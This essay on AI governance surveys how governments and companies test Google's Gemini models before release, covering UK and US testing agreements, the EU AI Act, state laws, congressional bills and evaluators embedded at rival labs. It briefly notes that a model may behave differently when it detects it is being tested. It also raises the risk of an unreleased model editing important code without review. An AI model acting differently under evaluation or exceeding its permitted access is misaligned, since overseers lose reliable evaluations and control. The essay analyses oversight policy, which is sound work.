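If access is voluntary, Google decides whether testers get the model. If access is required, Google must provide the model by law but may ignore the findings and launch anyway. If publication is required, the public learns something about the test or the model's dangers, so customers and journalists can react. If an official or a court has the power to delay or block a release, they can keep the model off the market until Google fixes it.

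A government can have one of these powers without the others. California requires companies to publish information about outside testing but does not require the testing itself. As far as the public knows, Google's agreements with UK AISI and CAISI provide only voluntary access. The classified review under the June 2026 executive order is also voluntary.

Yet the US government can already use other means to stop a model that worries it, as it did when it applied export controls to Anthropic. No federal law clearly requires Google to submit a model for testing, however. In July, Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced a bill by Lieu and Rep. Nathaniel Moran that would require a reliable way to switch off AI systems.

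### What Google's leaders have said

Hassabis suggested in an October 2023 interview with the Guardian that AI might one day need an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Google had not yet signed any of its current agreements.

Hassabis made a more specific proposal in July 2026, in an essay titled "A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age" and an interview with Axios. According to ChinaTechNews' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026), he proposed a body funded by the industry, staffed by technical experts and overseen by the US government. It would review models before deployment and coordinate action across the industry if serious risks emerged. Hassabis said that current cybersecurity risks should serve as an early warning, because future models could have more dangerous abilities in hacking, biology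 and nuclear technology.

*Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, under the supervision of a government agency. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. An AI body with the same powers would be much stronger than either of Google's testing agreements, because a company could not simply leave.

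Constantin writes that the body could slow the industry if needed. Google would find a general slowdown easier to accept than a veto on a single Gemini launch, since its rivals would have to wait too. A company that fears falling behind could sincerely want a general slowdown and still resist a veto on its own release. Funding also matters. FINRA shows that a body funded by its members can discipline them, but an AI equivalent would have only a few large members, each providing much of its budget.

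In May 2023, Hassabis and Shane Legg, another of Google DeepMind's founders, signed a one-sentence statement that called for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI and ranked that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not mention testing.

Google's policy staff have focused on the burdens of regulation. In February 2025, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called a draft of the EU's code for general-purpose AI a step in the wrong direction. On 30 July 2025 he announced that Google would sign the final version, but warned that steps that slow approvals, or requirements that expose trade secrets, could hold back AI in Europe. In comments to the White House in March 2025, Google urged the US government to oppose disclosure rules so broad that companies would have to reveal trade secrets or help foreign adversaries.

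These statements do not strictly contradict Hassabis's proposal, which came a year later and concerned an American body. But Walker presented steps that can slow approval as a danger, and the review before release that Hassabis presented as necessary is such a step. Google has accepted some required access by signing the European code. Hassabis's proposal is the furthest anyone at the company has publicly gone on stopping a release.

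### The rules in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce severe risks. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they are meeting this requirement, but those that don't sign still have to obey the Act.

The code's safety chapter requires companies to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model in addition to running their own tests, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip it if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not find suitable evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough.

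The first exception should be hard to use for a flagship like Gemini 4, which is meant to do more than earlier models, but the exception could cover many smaller updates. The evaluators may also be private firms, so Google can comply without involving any government institute.

The code requires more access than anything in Google's British memorandum. After a model goes on sale, the company must give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. If Google has no helpful-only version for its own use, the words "if one exists" may allow it to keep giving outside testers only a version with the safety filters switched off.

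The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if company documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a severe risk. It can then require a company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion.

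This is the strongest power over Gemini that any government has written into law specifically for AI models. But Google doesn't need the Commission's permission to launch a model, and customers may have been using it for months by the time the Commission has evaluated it and ordered its withdrawal.

### State laws and the White House accord

American states have concentrated on disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on requiring companies to implement and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though a company that used none can comply by saying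 so.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is trivial for Google, but a public finding that it broke the law would be more damaging.

Illinois went further. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the state's new law is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit can show whether a company followed its own safety procedures, but it need not involve attacking a model to see what it can do, and a developer may release several models between audits.

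Google also signed the White House accord of September 2026, along with Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

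In early December the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set a deadline for hiring outside auditors (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the deadline is 31 December and that standards for internal controls and board reviews follow in January. Google is therefore due to choose its auditor before those standards are due. It will presumably also pay the auditor, as companies pay their financial auditors. If the auditor only checks procedures, the accord will add little to government testing of Gemini. If it also examines models, Google will have accepted a new kind of outside scrutiny, though with no known duty to publish the results.

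The table shows how these arrangements compare.

| Arrangement | Outside access | Publication | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK memorandum | Voluntary | Not required | None |
| CAISI agreement | Voluntary | None known | None known |
| US review under the June order | Voluntary | Not required | None under the order |
| EU AI Act and code | Required, with exceptions | Limited | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
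| California SB 53 | Not required | Required | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Not required | Required | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Safety framework | None known |
| White House accord | Auditors promised by 31 December | None known | None |

### Three proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier models, none of which was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in who does the testing and when.

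The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July after releasing a much longer draft in June. The July version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)). It defined catastrophic risk partly by scale, as a material contribution to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

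The June draft would have required the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a private tester licensed by the government. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compares this to an independent crash test. The verifier would monitor risks continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. CAISI and other government bodies would decide how much risk was acceptable. If the verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could go to court. Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

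Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and it relies on independent verification organisations. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. In September, Schiff had called for a law requiring every company to have independent monitors inside it, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

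The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would change Google's position most. Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Under this proposal, they would have had to test Gemini 4 Argon before Google's own staff began to use it. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

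CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that safety should never depend "on a company's promise". Emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost immediately, but most of the measures would take 18 months to come into force. At the current pace, Google might release two generations of Gemini in that time.

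Google does not appear to have taken a public position on any of the three. MONITOR and the SAFE AI text were only days old, so its silence on them is unsurprising. Its silence on FRONTIER is more notable, because that bill had been public since July, when Hassabis made his own proposal. Like FRONTIER's verifiers, the body he proposed would put technical experts outside the civil service but under government supervision. However, he wants one body funded by the industry, while the bill would license several competing organisations. The SAFE AI Act, which would put government staff inside the laboratory, is furthest from his proposal.

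Anthropic's draft bill shows why a company's general support for regulation needs checking against specific legislative text. Politico published the draft in October, after Anthropic had been circulating it to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Google has published no comparable draft, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Hassabis's proposal a bill written by Google's lawyers would keep.

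### Evaluators inside rival companies

Google's two closest competitors have given outsiders more access than any American law requires. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of the non-profit METR would have access similar to its employees'. The company compared them to bank examiners, the government inspectors who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

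OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR; Apollo Research, which also tests Gemini; Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

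An evaluator embedded in a company could notice if engineers let an unreleased model edit important code without review. A government tester who receives the model a week before launch would see only the model, not how the company had used it. Embedding evaluators could therefore help address the danger of misalignment inside a company, which Google's agreements with governments hardly cover.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave its evaluators the power to stop a release. The arrangements are voluntary, so the companies could end or narrow them. The evaluators are also private organizations without access to classified information about weapons. But a report that the company cannot veto makes launching a dangerous model more embarrassing.

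Google does not appear to have done anything similar. Its work with outside testers and its double-blind pilot do not place any outsider among its staff. An accord auditor might work there, depending on what Google and the auditor agree. Google could also invite UK AISI to place staff at Google DeepMind in London, which would combine an insider's view with the institute's expertise and would need no new law.

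### The case against compulsory testing

Critics can reasonably argue that the science is too weak to justify stopping a product. The two institutes' results depend heavily on the time, tools and model version they get. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so even a good test could mislead a regulator.

Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous. A test flags 9 of the 10, but also wrongly flags 19 of the 190 safe ones. Only 9 of the 28 flagged models, or 32 per cent, are dangerous, so a regulator that banned every flagged model would be wrong about two times in three. The test would still be useful, because only one of the 172 models that passed would be dangerous. A sensible regulator would respond to a flag with a short delay and a closer examination, and ban the model only if that examination confirmed the danger. Weak tests are also a reason to be cautious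 about launching, unless one assumes that an untested model is safe.

Google's own policy staff have objected that testing could delay releases. A regulator with few experts could hold up a harmless model for months while competitors abroad carried on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a blueprint that would avoid such delays. Companies would have to submit models to CAISI, but CAISI could not block a release, and the requirement would lapse at a deadline. The institute points out that this rule would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. CAISI's budget is so small that a company might often be able to wait out the deadline. The institute also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

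A deadline that testers could extend once, by showing evidence of a specific danger, would keep an inactive regulator from delaying a company's release indefinitely and still protect the public from rushed testing. Google could also shorten the wait by giving testers the model earlier.

Leaks are a serious concern because each additional group with access to unreleased models is another target for thieves, and a helpful-only Gemini would be especially valuable to them. UK AISI's July incident showed that a government institute can lose control of its tests. But voluntary testing carries the same risk, and a law could set security standards that the current agreements are not known to contain. Methods like the one in Google's double-blind pilot could reduce the risk further, at least for tests made of fixed questions.

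The British government's main objection to mandatory testing is that companies might leave. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law requiring independent tests in a BBC interview in December. He warned that if Britain acted alone, it could lose access to technology developed overseas. Google signed the EU's code and still sells Gemini there, which partly answers this objection. However, the EU is a much larger market than Britain, and a British veto before release would be stricter than anything in the code. A law that guaranteed UK AISI access to models but gave it no power to block their release would give companies less reason to stay away.

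Supporters of mandatory testing argue that voluntary promises fail when they are needed. In a letter to Senate leaders in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory, independent audits of models before both internal and external deployment. Voluntary access is least reliable when a company is in financial trouble or far behind its rivals, because it would then have the most to gain from skipping a test. Google was under some of this pressure in 2026, after nearly a year without a new flagship model.

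The risk of political misuse is harder to address. An administration could hold up a model because its maker had refused a military contract or supported the other party, and then cite a secret test. Keeping testing voluntary wouldn't prevent this, because the government can use export controls instead, as it did with Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon. Companies could be safer under a law that required officials to give reasons and allowed only the temporary, court-reviewed restrictions that the Center for American Progress has proposed. The June draft of the FRONTIER proposal included part of this protection, because an attorney general would have had to persuade a judge. Hassabis's industry-funded testing body would be somewhat more independent of the White House, but the US government would still oversee it.
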